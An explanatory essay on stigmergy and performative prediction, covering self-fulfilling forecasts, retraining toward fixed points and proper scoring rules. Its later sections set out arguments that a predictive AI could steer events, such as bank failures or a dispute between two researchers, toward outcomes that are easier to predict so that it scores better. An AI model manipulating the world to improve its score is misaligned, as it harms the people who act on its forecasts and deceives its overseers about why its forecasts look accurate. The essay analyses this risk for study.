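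The edge of the disc was hardly curved, but water evaporated from it quickly, as it did from the tips. The researchers confirmed this without termites by wetting the clay with salt water and seeing where the salt built up. A pillar could therefore attract more pellets just because its tip dries fastest, without any special mark. These were small groups in the early stages of building, so the result does not rule out pheromones elsewhere. Facchini and colleagues cite evidence that a termite queen's pheromone guides the building of her chamber in another species. But the result means that an ordinary physical change can serve as a signal, much as the walker's position in the corridor recorded the colour of the lamp.

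Traces can also mark where not to go. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single giant cell with no nervous system, leaves slime behind as it crawls and tends to avoid places that already have some. Reid, Latty, Dussutour and Beekman (2012), in *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial "memory" to navigate in complex environments*, put a U-shaped trap between the organism and a source of sugar. On clean agar, nearly all of the slime moulds reached the sugar. When the researchers coated the agar with slime beforehand, so that an organism's own trail no longer stood out, only about a third did. This is a more direct test of external memory than the bridge experiments, because the researchers masked the trail without altering the organism.

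### How much do insects remember?

None of these organisms is stateless. The slime mould thickens the tubes in its body that lie near food, and *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of its cognition, treats this as a physical memory of where the food was. Termites use individual memory and a sense of their own body position, according to Facchini and colleagues. When ants choose a path, they may combine the pheromone with other cues, including their memory of the route, the geometry of the trail and the presence of other ants (*Ant Lasius niger joining one-way trails go against the flow*). Desert ants, which often forage without trails, get home by keeping a running estimate of how far and in what direction they have walked.

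An ant can remember a route, so *Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms* goes too far in describing social insects as unable to remember their actions. It does seem right that they do not know the overall state of the colony. A forager on the bridge has no count of crossings, and nothing suggests that a termite remembers a plan of the nest.

Real insects have more memory than a stateless predictor, which weakens the analogy, but they do not appear to need that memory for basic trail formation. When Perna and colleagues gave simulated ants the proportional turning rule, the ants formed trails without any memory of earlier pheromone concentrations. In *Active Inferants*, which models ants as systems that predict what they will sense, the simulated colony solves a T-shaped maze using a "map" that exists only as cues in the maze.

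The comparison also works better if each ant corresponds to a single query rather than to the whole predictor. Ants from one colony follow much the same rule, and on the bridge they influence each other mostly through the trail. Two queries to the bank forecaster are likewise linked only through the bank, though depositors' decisions make that link much noisier than the trail.

### Where the colony's goal comes from

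Perna and colleagues filmed ants in an arena with no food. The ants still formed trails, then abandoned some and reinforced others. The loop of marking and following operated even though the trails led to nothing the colony could use, so something besides the loop must explain why trails are usually good for ants.

The usual explanation is natural selection. Most workers never reproduce, so a worker's rule for laying or following trails persists only if it helps the colony produce new queens and males. Colonies whose rules brought in more food left more descendants with similar rules. WHYY's *Jersey scientists probe mystery of army ant 'living' bridges* describes how army ants make bridges from their own bodies. An ant at a gap stops when others pile up behind her and stays until she no longer feels traffic over her back. Simon Garnier, who studies these bridges, said that the colony has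 no architect, and that the ants are like little robots whose rules suit their environment because millions of years of evolution shaped them.

Selection can also produce both the habit of leaving a trace in the environment and the habit of responding to it. Some leaf-cutter ants cut leaves in a tree and let them fall, and others collect them from the ground. Dropping leaves seems useful only if other ants collect them, but the simulations in *Evolution of self-organised division of labour driven by stigmergy in leaf-cutter ants* suggest that the two habits can still evolve gradually, because the dropped leaves pile up where any ant may find them without having to climb the tree.

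For both the wasp and the foraging ant, the answer to the working test depends on whether one includes the evolutionary history that produced their behavior. The wasp that built a second funnel did not adjust its behavior, although the funnel would now be useless. But if funnels of that shape had always harmed the wasps' offspring, wasps would by now build something else. The building rule therefore depends on its effects through past selection, much as the newspaper kept the forecaster whose readers stayed calm.

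Artificial versions of stigmergy make it easier to see where the goal enters, because somebody has to write it down. Bonabeau and colleagues describe a method for finding a short tour through a set of cities. Simulated ants make complete tours, and after each round the program updates the pheromone τ on every link:

τ ← (1 − ρ)τ + Σ Q/L

Here ρ is the share that evaporates, Q is a constant, and the sum runs over the ants that used the link, with L the length of each ant's tour. Later ants prefer links with more pheromone, so they increasingly use links from short tours. If a programmer replaced Q/L with Q × L, the same loop would favour long tours. The loop supplies the memory and the amplification in both cases, but this one term in the deposit rule determines what it amplifies. Some real ants have a counterpart to this term, since they lay more pheromone after finding richer food, as *Ant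 Algorithms for Discrete Optimization* mentions.

*Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2014) describes small climbing robots that stack bricks into structures. A user specifies the finished structure, and a program converts it in advance into traffic directions and rules about when a robot may add a brick. Each robot then works independently. It keeps track of its own position but learns about the others' progress only from the bricks it encounters. A robot could join late or break down without anyone having to inform the rest. The team reliably builds what the user specified, and the same robots would build something else if given a different design.

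Stigmergy therefore shows that a group of simple individuals can store the memory for a long project in their environment. It is much weaker evidence that a goal arises from the loop alone, because the ants, the tour-finding program and the robots all follow rules that came from a process that favoured certain results.

### Order without selection

One could reply that this overstates the role of selection. People who cross a lawn flatten the grass, others follow the flattened strip because it is easier to walk on, and soon a path forms that nobody planned. Water runs down the deepest channel and makes it deeper. *Bacterial Stigmergy* applies the concept of stigmergy to nonliving systems as well as living ones. Even the ants' shortcut may be a by-product of trail-following, which selection could have favoured just because it kept ants from getting lost. Any walkers that mark their route and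 follow marks will tend to settle on the shorter of two branches if both are open from the start, because the shorter one gets its marks first.

The reply is right that useful order can appear without selection for that particular result. But in the useful examples, the individuals already have aims. The people on the lawn want to reach the other side, and the ants are carrying food to a nest. The path makes these aims easier to achieve but does not create them. The river has no aim, and its channel is useful only to someone else, such as a person with a boat.

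The delayed-branch result is also evidence against the idea that the loop itself seeks short routes. If it did, opening a shorter route later should have changed the colony's behaviour, and in 18 trials it did not. The loop strengthens whichever branch gets ahead early, which is usually the shorter one when both open together. The colony drifts toward an attractor, and the starting conditions determine which one.

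The reply does show how easy it is to mistake such drift for a goal. An observer who had seen only the 14 trials with both branches open could reasonably have concluded that the colony was looking for the shortest path, and would have predicted its behaviour well. Only a change in the order of events exposed the difference. Likewise, if a forecaster and its readers keep arriving at the same outcome, that alone is weak evidence that anything in the loop favours it.

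Trails may at first shorten journeys only as a by-product, but colonies that lay slightly better trails then gain an advantage, and selection can begin to act on the shortcut itself. For a forecaster, the equivalent step would require something like the newspaper's choice among its ten forecasters.

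## What happens when a prediction changes what it predicts?

Depositors who wrongly believe a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) described an invented example, the Last National Bank, which is flourishing in 1932 and has plenty of cash. One Wednesday, a rumour that it cannot pay brings two dozen factory workers to its counters. The queue frightens other depositors into joining, and their withdrawals leave the bank insolvent. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that prompts behaviour that makes it true. The prophet can then cite the failure as proof of having been right all along, so the mistaken belief persists.

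Merton contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit no forecast can affect. His main subject was racial discrimination. Many white trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because, they said, Black workers broke strikes. Thousands of Black workers, shut out of the unions and many other jobs, took work from employers facing strikes. To show that the exclusion came first, Merton noted that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries where unions had begun to admit Black workers.

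A record of correct predictions doesn't show whether the predictions caused the outcomes. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, therefore counts a belief as self-fulfilling only if a different belief would have led to a different outcome. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved be wrong about the cause. British drivers keep left because they expect others to, but they know this, so their habit doesn't count as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

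The surest way to learn what would have happened without a belief is to change the belief. In some experiments, researchers pick pupils at random, tell a teacher that they have unusual potential, and compare the pupils' results with their classmates' at the end of the year. This is hard to do with banks, so economic historians instead check whether a bank's earlier accounts and outside shocks predict its failure. They treat failures that these don't predict as possible runs.

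### Can a public forecast be correct?

A forecast can also make itself wrong. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) repeats a stock example from the philosopher R. C. Buck, in which an economist expects a glut of wheat and predicts a low price. Growers believe the forecast and plant other crops, so the glut never comes. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), Oskar Morgenstern argued in a 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible for this reason.

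In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a forecaster can often still be correct by allowing for people's reaction before choosing what to announce. Suppose that after a forecast of P dollars, growers adjust their planting so that wheat sells for 9 − 0.5P dollars. A forecast of 4 dollars produces a price of 7, and a forecast of 7 produces a price of 5.50. But a forecast of 6 produces a price of 6, so it is correct even though growers react to it.

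When a forecaster announces a probability p for an event, the reaction function f gives the event's true probability after the announcement, f(p). The forecast is correct if f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of f. On a graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis, correct forecasts are where the curve of f meets the diagonal on which the two are equal. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the curve must be on or above the diagonal at p = 0 and on or below it at p = 1. If the curve has no breaks, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, so at least one correct forecast exists.

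This argument covers a single number. Grunberg and Modigliani handled several related forecasts at once with Brouwer's theorem, which states that any continuous map of a suitable bounded region into itself has at least one fixed point. Herbert Simon applied the same idea to election polls in the same year. There may be more than one fixed point, however. If a curve meets the diagonal several times, there are several correct forecasts, and the theorem doesn't determine which one to publish.

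The slope of f depends on how people respond to what they expect others to do. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, so a gloomier forecast makes failure more likely and f slopes upward. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect a jam there are hermits, and for them f slopes downward.

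Palacio-Vera also objects that to find the correct forecast, the forecaster must know f, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may never learn this. This is a good objection to any forecaster who must get the number right at the first attempt, but a weaker one if people or forecasters can learn from their errors. In Palacio-Vera's own model, people revise their expectations after each error. This makes a correct public forecast possible even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people will believe it, provided that there are enough hermits and a correct private forecast is possible.

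### When no forecast is correct

A break in the curve can remove the fixed point. Suppose a bank has a 30% chance of failing if left alone and a 10% chance if the central bank lends to it, and the central bank lends whenever the published forecast is 20% or more. No forecast can then be correct, because any forecast below 20% leaves the risk at 30%, and any forecast of 20% or more reduces it to 10%.

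Harel collects other breaks in continuity from the literature. With ten voters, a candidate's share of the vote can only be a multiple of 10%. Newspapers round their polls, and shoppers react quite differently to a price of $40 than to $39.99. The voting example is a weaker objection when the prediction is a probability, since a candidate's chance of winning can take any value. Rounding may also matter little if an answer correct to the nearest percentage point is good enough. Cutoffs that trigger a large response, such as the central bank's, are harder to dismiss, and institutions use them often.

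There may also be no stable reaction function. In Harel's example, physicists correctly calculate that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. The forecast prompts an engineer to invent one that can. Nobody could have included the invention in f beforehand. Harel concedes that inventions upset forecasts whether or not anyone is reacting to them, so this is partly a general limit on prediction. In other cases, people act to prove the forecaster wrong.

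Economists never fully settled how common such failures are. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, there may be no statistically correct public prediction unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that most self-defeating forecasts have at least one correct alternative. The two claims are compatible, because Jordan showed only that there can be cases with no correct prediction. But together they limit the 1954 theorem to smooth reactions, and a forecaster would have to check in each case whether reactions are smooth.

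### Retraining on the results

Developers usually deploy a predictive model, collect new data and retrain it, without trying to work out how its predictions affect outcomes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) examines where repeated retraining leads when the model affects the data. In one example, a lender charges risky applicants more interest, which makes them more likely to default.

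They describe a model by its parameters θ, and the world's response by a distribution map D, where D(θ) is the distribution of the data that appears after deployment of θ. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) scores the model on an observation z. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, meaning the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data it brings about itself. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data the first model brought about. For a single probability scored by squared error, a stable forecast is a fixed point of f, so *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) identifies performative stability with the correct public prediction of 1954.

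Suppose that many similar banks receive the same forecast p each year, and that each then fails with probability

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p

At the end of each year, the developers set the next forecast to the observed failure rate, which is the best forecast for that year's data. They begin at 0, and 20% of the banks fail. They then announce 0.2, and 30% fail. The next forecasts are 0.3 and 0.35. Even if the developers don't know how a forecast affects the failure rate, their forecasts approach 0.4, where 40% of the banks fail and retraining changes nothing.

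### The honest forecast and the best score

The forecast of 0.4 is correct, but it doesn't have the lowest expected loss. If an event has true probability f and the forecast is p, the expected squared loss is

f(1 − f) + (f − p)²

The first term measures how unpredictable the event is, and is largest when f is one half. The second measures the error in the forecast. If the forecast doesn't affect the event, only the second term depends on p, so the predictor does best by reporting its honest estimate. If the forecast does affect the event, the first term also depends on p, and the predictor may score better with a less accurate forecast that makes the event easier to predict.

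With f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the two terms add up to 0.2 + 0.1p. The honest forecast of 0.4 has an expected loss of 0.24. Announcing 0 has the lowest expected loss, 0.2, even though that forecast is false, since a fifth of the banks still fail.

The false forecast helps the banks here by halving their failure rate. For slightly weaker banks, with f(p) = 0.4 + 0.5p, the correct forecast is 0.8, with an expected loss of 0.16. Announcing certain failure lowers the expected loss to 0.1 but raises the failure rate from 80% to 90%. The score rewards predictability in both cases, and whether that is good for depositors depends on f.

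| Probability of failure after forecast p | Correct forecast | Retraining from 0 | Forecast with the lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.5p | 0.4 | 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, … | 0 |
| 0.4 + 0.5p | 0.8 | 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, … | 1 |
| 1 − p | 0.5 | 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 0.5 |
| 0.3 if p is below 0.2, otherwise 0.1 | None | 0, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3, … | 0.2 |

In the last row, the best-scoring forecast is exactly the number that triggers the central bank's loan. The loan lowers the true risk to 10%, but if the forecaster announced 10%, the bank would not lend and the risk would be 30%.

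The honest forecast and the best-scoring one can differ even when the answers are less extreme. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin whose bias depends partly on a visible feature and partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers for their formulas, the stable forecasts are 63% heads for one value of the feature and 37% for the other. The optimal forecasts, 70% and 30%, are both more extreme than the chances they bring about, which are 65% and 35%.

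### When does retraining settle?

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε, the sensitivity of the distribution map, limits how far the data distribution can move when the model changes by a given amount. The distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. The strong convexity γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward, and the smoothness β limits how fast its slope can change as either the model or the data changes. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is less than 1, repeated retraining converges to the same model from every starting point.

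Squared loss has β = γ = 2, so the condition is that ε is below 1. For the banks with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, moving the forecast by ten points moves the failure rate by five, so ε = 0.5. This is why the gap between the forecast and 0.4 halves every year. When f(p) = 1 − p, the sensitivity ε is 1 and the guarantee no longer applies. A correct forecast exists at 0.5, but retraining alternates between 0 and 1 without reaching it.

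Retraining can fail to settle even when a model has only a weak effect on the world. Perdomo and colleagues give a case with a linear loss, which has no curvature, so the best response to any data is an extreme value. Retraining then flips between 1 and −1, however weakly the model affects the data. They also proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when the effect is weak and the loss is strongly convex, but the gap this allows can be large. For the first group of banks, their formula allows a distance of 0.5, half of the whole range, and the actual distance is 0.4. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) warns that a model's stability has little bearing on whether its performative risk is low.

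These conditions arise from retraining only on the latest data. If the developers average all the data so far, then for f(p) = 1 − p they announce 0, then 1, then 0.5, and stay there. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* generalises this result. A learning method has "no regret" if, over many rounds, its average loss is no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight on the same data. Farina and Perdomo prove that picking at random among the models such a method has produced is performatively stable for any distribution map. But a single stable model can be computationally intractable to find when ε exceeds γ/β, and may not exist if the map is discontinuous.

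The central bank's cutoff shows what the random mixture means in practice. A forecaster who averages all past failure rates announces 0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.167, 0.2, 0.18 and so on, alternating between 20% and slightly less. From then on, the central bank lends in every other round. The failure rate averages 20%, so no single forecast would have done much better on those data. The forecasts settle near 20%, but the risk keeps changing from round to round and is not close to 20% in any of them.

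### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Perdomo shows that a randomising forecaster can achieve this, up to a small error, however its forecasts affect outcomes. The proof borrows methods that work even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, so the result also holds when people try to prove the forecaster wrong. The forecaster doesn't need to know f in advance, and its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. For smooth tests of calibration, this result answers Morgenstern more fully than the 1954 theorem did, because it shows how to find the forecasts and doesn't require the reaction to them to be smooth.

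Perdomo then shows that a forecaster can be almost perfectly calibrated and still have a high expected loss. Suppose that when the forecast is p, the event's true probability is p + 0.01 if p is at most one half, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. A forecaster who mixes forecasts of 50% and just above 50% is almost perfectly calibrated. But the event is then about as uncertain as a coin toss, and the expected loss is about 0.25, the highest that any forecast produces. A forecast of 0 would have made the event happen only 1% of the time, with an expected loss of 0.01.

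Someone who compared the calibrated forecasts with the outcomes might conclude that the forecaster had no influence. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should use its influence and "actively *steer* the data". That follows if the forecasts exist to improve a score. But a better score may only mean that the world has become more predictable, as with the banks that a forecast of certain failure pushed closer to ruin. The designers of a predictor without aims of its own would have reason to prefer the calibrated forecaster, even with its poor score.

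### A world that remembers earlier forecasts

So far, each year's banks have responded only to that year's forecast. In the stateful setting of Brown and colleagues, earlier forecasts matter too. Some groups may hear about a new model late and keep responding to an old one, or the whole population may move only part of the way toward its eventual response. A stable outcome is now a pair of a model and a distribution, where the model is the best fit to the distribution and the distribution no longer changes while that model is in use.

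In the bank example, suppose half of last year's failure rate carries over and half responds to the new forecast, p, so the new rate is 0.5 × (old rate) + 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.5p). If the rate begins at 0 and the developers retrain every year, their forecasts are 0, 0.1, 0.175, 0.23, 0.27. They still approach 0.4, but the gap shrinks by a quarter each year instead of a half. Brown and colleagues also study a method in which the institution keeps one model in place until the population has settled before retraining. For the banks, this restores the original series of 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35, but takes many more years.

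State can also prevent retraining from settling. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the next outcome is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the last outcome and θ is the current prediction. Retraining sets the prediction equal to the last outcome, so each prediction is 1 plus 2ε times the previous one. With ε = 0.6, the predictions are 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and keep growing without limit. Without the εd term, they would settle at 2.5. State tightens the convergence condition from ε < γ/β to ε < γ/(β + γ), which for squared loss lowers the limit on ε from 1 to 0.5.

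The forecaster in this example is stateless between trainings, and each retraining copies the latest outcome. The runaway growth occurs because the influence of its predictions persists in the world and returns through the training data. Someone who tested the forecaster on a single round would see a modest effect and could easily miss the growth.

### When harm makes a model look accurate

In medicine, a prediction can worsen the outcome it predicts, because doctors may withhold treatment from patients whose prospects look poor. Suppose a hospital treats 100 frail and 100 robust patients, and 40% of the frail patients and 10% of the robust patients die. A model trained on these records predicts exactly those risks. The hospital then uses the model to save resources by no longer treating anyone whose predicted risk of death is above 30%. Without treatment, 70% of frail patients die.

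Deaths rise from 50 to 80, yet the model now appears better at distinguishing patients who die from those who survive. A common measure of this is how often the model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, counting ties as half. This measure rises from 0.70 to 0.81. The model's 40% risk estimate for frail patients is now too low, but retraining corrects it to 70%. The hospital continues to withhold treatment from these patients and 70% of them continue to die, so the model is performatively stable, meaning that retraining it on the resulting data no longer changes its predictions.

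The banks' trouble came from a conflict between the honest forecast and the best score, but here the honest forecast also scores best. For frail patients, 70% is the only correct forecast, and it has the lowest expected loss, 0.21, because a forecast low enough to secure treatment would have an expected loss of at least 0.25. An auditor who checked for honesty, stability and accuracy would find nothing wrong. The harm comes from the treatment rule, and an experiment of the kind Biggs describes could expose it. If the hospital hid the forecasts from the doctors of a random half of the frail patients, and those doctors treated them as before, 40% of that half would die instead of 70%.

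Forecasts can also prompt people to help. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* describes data from public schools in Wisconsin, where schools offer support to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The likelihood of graduation jumped for these students. If a model identified them well, some of its warnings would therefore turn out to be wrong, and it might look less accurate the more it helped. In both settings, accuracy after deployment does not show whether the forecasts helped.

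### Drift for the banks, feedback for the error

Repeated retraining corrects errors in the forecast. If more banks fail than the developers predicted, they raise the forecast, much as a thermostat responds to a cold room. This is feedback, and it serves the developers' goal of accurate forecasts. The failure rate itself only drifts. It settles at 40% because the correction stops there, and nothing in the procedure favours 40% over any other rate.

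Now suppose the reaction is reversed, so that gloomy forecasts bring the banks help and f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p. Retraining from 0 gives 0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.45 and again approaches 0.4. The numbers are chosen to keep the correct forecast the same, and retraining approaches it whether alarm hurts the banks or helps them. But the forecast with the lowest expected loss moves from 0 to 0.425. A forecaster that minimised performative risk would change its answer because its influence had changed, even though the correct forecast had not. Under the causal test of agency, this is adaptation to the effects of its outputs.

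The same contrast appears in the slopes that a learning algorithm would follow. If the algorithm treats the data as given, the expected squared loss changes with p at the rate 2(p − f(p)), which is zero at the honest forecast. If it also counts the effect of p on the event, the rate is

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p)

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function. For the original banks this equals 0.1 everywhere, so lowering the forecast always lowers the loss, all the way down to 0. The second term is where steering enters. Ordinary retraining leaves it out, and so does the gradual version that Perdomo and colleagues analyse, which takes one step along the first slope after each deployment.

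Including the second term requires information about how people respond, which one round of data under one forecast doesn't supply. *Outside the Echo Chamber* describes a method that first estimates the distribution map and then chooses the model with the lowest performative risk under that estimate. This is planning, with the score as its objective. Perdomo and colleagues compare such a model to the leader in a game who moves first and anticipates the others' replies. Brown and colleagues point out that retraining never explores by trying out a forecast to learn its effects. Some training methods try out different outputs and keep those that score well, and they could learn to account for the second term without anyone writing it down.

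## When several predictions would each come true, what decides between them?

Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening if the published forecast is below 50%, and a 70% chance otherwise. A forecast of 2% will be correct, and so will a forecast of 70%. Both are fixed points, so requiring the forecaster to be honest does not settle which one it publishes. Whatever decides between them also determines whether the event has a 2% or a 70% chance of happening.

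One argument, posted on an online forum for AI safety research, is that a powerful predictor would choose among these predictions as an agent would. In the example given, a model learns to predict the video from a camera in an AI laboratory. The researchers consult the model when they decide whom to hire or what to study, so its predictions change what the camera later records. A good enough model will account for this influence, and it can then be accurate only by giving a fixed point, which is a prediction that comes true once the researchers have read it. A complex world will have many fixed points, and some will score better than others because the events they bring about are less random or take less computation to work out. According to the argument, the model will output the fixed point that is easiest to predict, because training favours better scores.

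Suppose two of the researchers, Alice and Bob, suspect each other of plotting. If the model predicts that Alice will denounce Bob, Bob spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, Bob makes peace and she supports him. On this view, the model will publish whichever story is simpler to predict, regardless of how it affects Alice and Bob.

The weak step is the last one. Training can improve a model's score without ever comparing the scores of different fixed points.

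### Retraining and searching

In the opening example, the expected squared loss is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 at the lower fixed point and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 at the upper one. If the developers begin with a forecast of 60% and retrain on the observed frequency, the event happens 70% of the time, so they move the forecast to 70%, and it stays there. If they had begun at 40%, they would have ended at 2%. Retraining doesn't compare the two losses in either case. A forecaster that calculated the expected loss of every number it could publish, including the number's effect on the event, would pick 2%.

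The searching forecaster chooses the easier event because it searches over the effects of its possible forecasts. It needs no memory to do this, as long as the query describes how people react to forecasts. The retrained forecaster's answer does depend on its history, because its starting point determines where it ends up.

The causal test of agency separates the two forecasters in the same way. Suppose people's habits change, so that a forecast of 50% or more now raises the event's probability to 99.5% instead of 70%. The expected loss at the upper fixed point falls to about 0.005, so the searching forecaster switches from 2% to 99.5%. A forecaster that retraining has brought to 2% stays there.

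Whether the search does harm depends on the event. If the event is a bank's failure, a forecast of 2% protects the bank. If the event is the bank's survival, the same search almost guarantees that the bank fails, even though the forecast is honest.

### A retraction and a counterexample

The argument's author later withdrew it. Suppose the model gives story A a probability of 70% and story B 30%, then publishes one story at a time, drawn at random from those probabilities. If each story comes true whenever the model publishes it, A happens 70% of the time, as the model predicted. Nothing pushes the model toward B, even if B is easier to predict. The author concluded that the weights would instead depend on the learning method's biases, with simpler fixed points getting more.

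Another contributor gave a procedure that settles on the worse-scoring fixed point. A machine must say whether an event has a probability above 30%. If it answers yes, the event happens with probability 90%, and if it answers no, the event never happens. Either answer is correct once given, but "no" makes the outcome certain and so easier to predict.

At first the machine answers yes half the time, and the event happens in about 45% of a million simulated runs. Since 45% is above 30%, the correct answer is yes, and the procedure moves the machine 1% of the way toward always answering yes, from 0.5 to 0.505. After thousands of such steps, it nearly always answers yes, and the event stays harder to predict than it had to be. If the machine had started by answering yes less than a third of the time, the event would have happened in fewer than 30% of the runs, and the same procedure would have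 moved it toward answering no.

The author had objected that training adjusts the whole neural network, so it would also tune any search for fixed points inside the network to score well. The other contributor replied that the network in this example reduces to a single adjustable number and would behave the same way. This reply answers the objection for this example, but not for a network large enough to contain a search.

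Gradual updating can still drift toward predictable events. Suppose that when a model publishes story A, A happens 99% of the time and B happens otherwise, but when it publishes B, B always happens. If the model publishes A 70% of the time, A happens 69.3% of the time. If the developers then retrain the model to match that frequency, and repeat this each round, A's share shrinks by a hundredth per round because publishing B never produces A to offset the loss. A's share halves about every 69 rounds.

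Random variation can have a similar effect. Suppose the developers in the opening example retrain on only ten observations per round. At a forecast of 70%, the event has a 5% chance each round of happening fewer than five times, which pushes the next forecast below 50% and soon down to about 2%. The chance of jumping back is less than one in a million per round. After a hundred rounds, the developers would almost certainly find their forecaster at the easier fixed point, even though no step in the process compared the losses. With a thousand observations per round, the drop from 70% would almost never happen.

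### Does the predictor have to model itself?

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) brought these questions to a wider audience. In it, a forecasting system meant to maximise accuracy ends up interfering with the world in unintended ways (Sempere 2020, *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*). An intern argues that several predictions could each fulfil themselves, so the machine must somehow choose between them. A mathematician replies that the learning algorithm only moves its outputs toward past observations, so it might cycle without ever reaching a fixed point. Demski later said the ending was partly meant to suggest that none of the characters had got it right.

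Two days after the story appeared, John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that such a machine would not make self-fulfilling forecasts by default. Learning algorithms treat data about themselves like any other data. The machine's model of the world might include a box that makes accurate predictions, but nothing would identify that box as the machine itself. To predict the box's output in detail, the machine would have to simulate the box simulating itself, and so on without end. It would probably use a rough description of the box instead, and would then have no particular reason to choose a forecast for being self-fulfilling.

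One critic replied that training favours simple models, and that a model is simpler if it uses the same machinery to make predictions and to represent the predictor. Maxwell answered that this might make the model good at predicting its own outputs without making it aware of itself as an entity.

Another critic traced the disagreement to the training data. If the developers train on a fixed set of past situations and outcomes, no forecast can affect the outcome that scores it, so training doesn't reward finding fixed points. If they publish each forecast and score it on what happens next, a model that allows for its own influence can score better than one that ignores it. Maxwell replied that the second setup was closer to reinforcement learning than to the design in question. Distinguishing models by how they are trained seems more useful than distinguishing them by self-awareness, because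 it concerns whether a self-fulfilling forecast can be rewarded.

A further reply showed how a rough description of the box could decide between fixed points. Suppose the machine believes that the box always announces the self-fulfilling answer that leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. A low answer will make them neglect the digital copies and keep paper ones, which need paperclips, so the machine expects the box to announce the lowest answer that would come true. Since that answer would be correct once announced, the machine gives it, and its belief about the box proves true. The story is consistent, but it doesn't explain how the machine would acquire such a belief, and a belief that the box minimises paperclips would confirm itself equally well.

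Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019), describes several ways a machine without a sense of self can reach a fixed point. In the simplest, the operators ask the same question repeatedly and include the machine's previous answer in each query, so the machine can be stateless throughout. Each time, it predicts how people will respond to that previous answer. For the banks with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the answers would approach 40%, as they did with yearly retraining, but within a morning and without any change to the weights. Two machines without a sense of self could also reach a fixed point by reading each other's forecasts.

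A machine could also reach a fixed point within a single query. Suppose it drafts a million accounts of the future, each with a different announcement by some forecaster known to be accurate. It discards as implausible every account in which the announcement turns out wrong, so only self-fulfilling announcements remain. Maxwell conceded that a machine might get stuck before reaching a fixed point if it instead revises one account step by step, keeping each change that makes the account more plausible.

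These routes explain how a predictor could reach a fixed point, but mostly not which one. With repeated use, the fixed point depends on the first answer. The machine with a million drafts still needs a rule for choosing among the drafts that would come true. If it keeps the most probable one, it will favour a prediction of 2% over one of 70% in the opening example, because the likelier outcome has a probability of 98% under the first and only 70% under the second. An ordinary search for plausible drafts can therefore produce a preference for predictable events.

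### What the score rewards

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster with no influence on the event gets the best expected score only by reporting its true belief. Squared error and the logarithmic score that developers use to train language models are both strictly proper. McCarthy stated the assumption of no influence in 1956, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. When a forecaster can influence the event, proper rules can reward it for manipulating the event, as Chan (2022) showed in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*.

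*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem for all strictly proper scoring rules. For a yes-or-no event, let G(p) be the expected score for forecasting p when p is the true probability. Under every strictly proper rule, the graph of G curves upward, so the best-scoring fixed point is always the one with the lowest or the highest probability.

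Which end wins depends on the rule. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run, and the probability of a run after a forecast of p is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Squared error gives 10% and 90% the same expected loss, 0.09, but a rule with G(p) = p² favours 90%, and a rule with G(p) = (1 − p)² favours 10%. Both rules are strictly proper, as *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (2022) points out, and a forecaster without influence would give the same honest answer under either. A designer who picked one for convenience could therefore make a bank run more likely without noticing.

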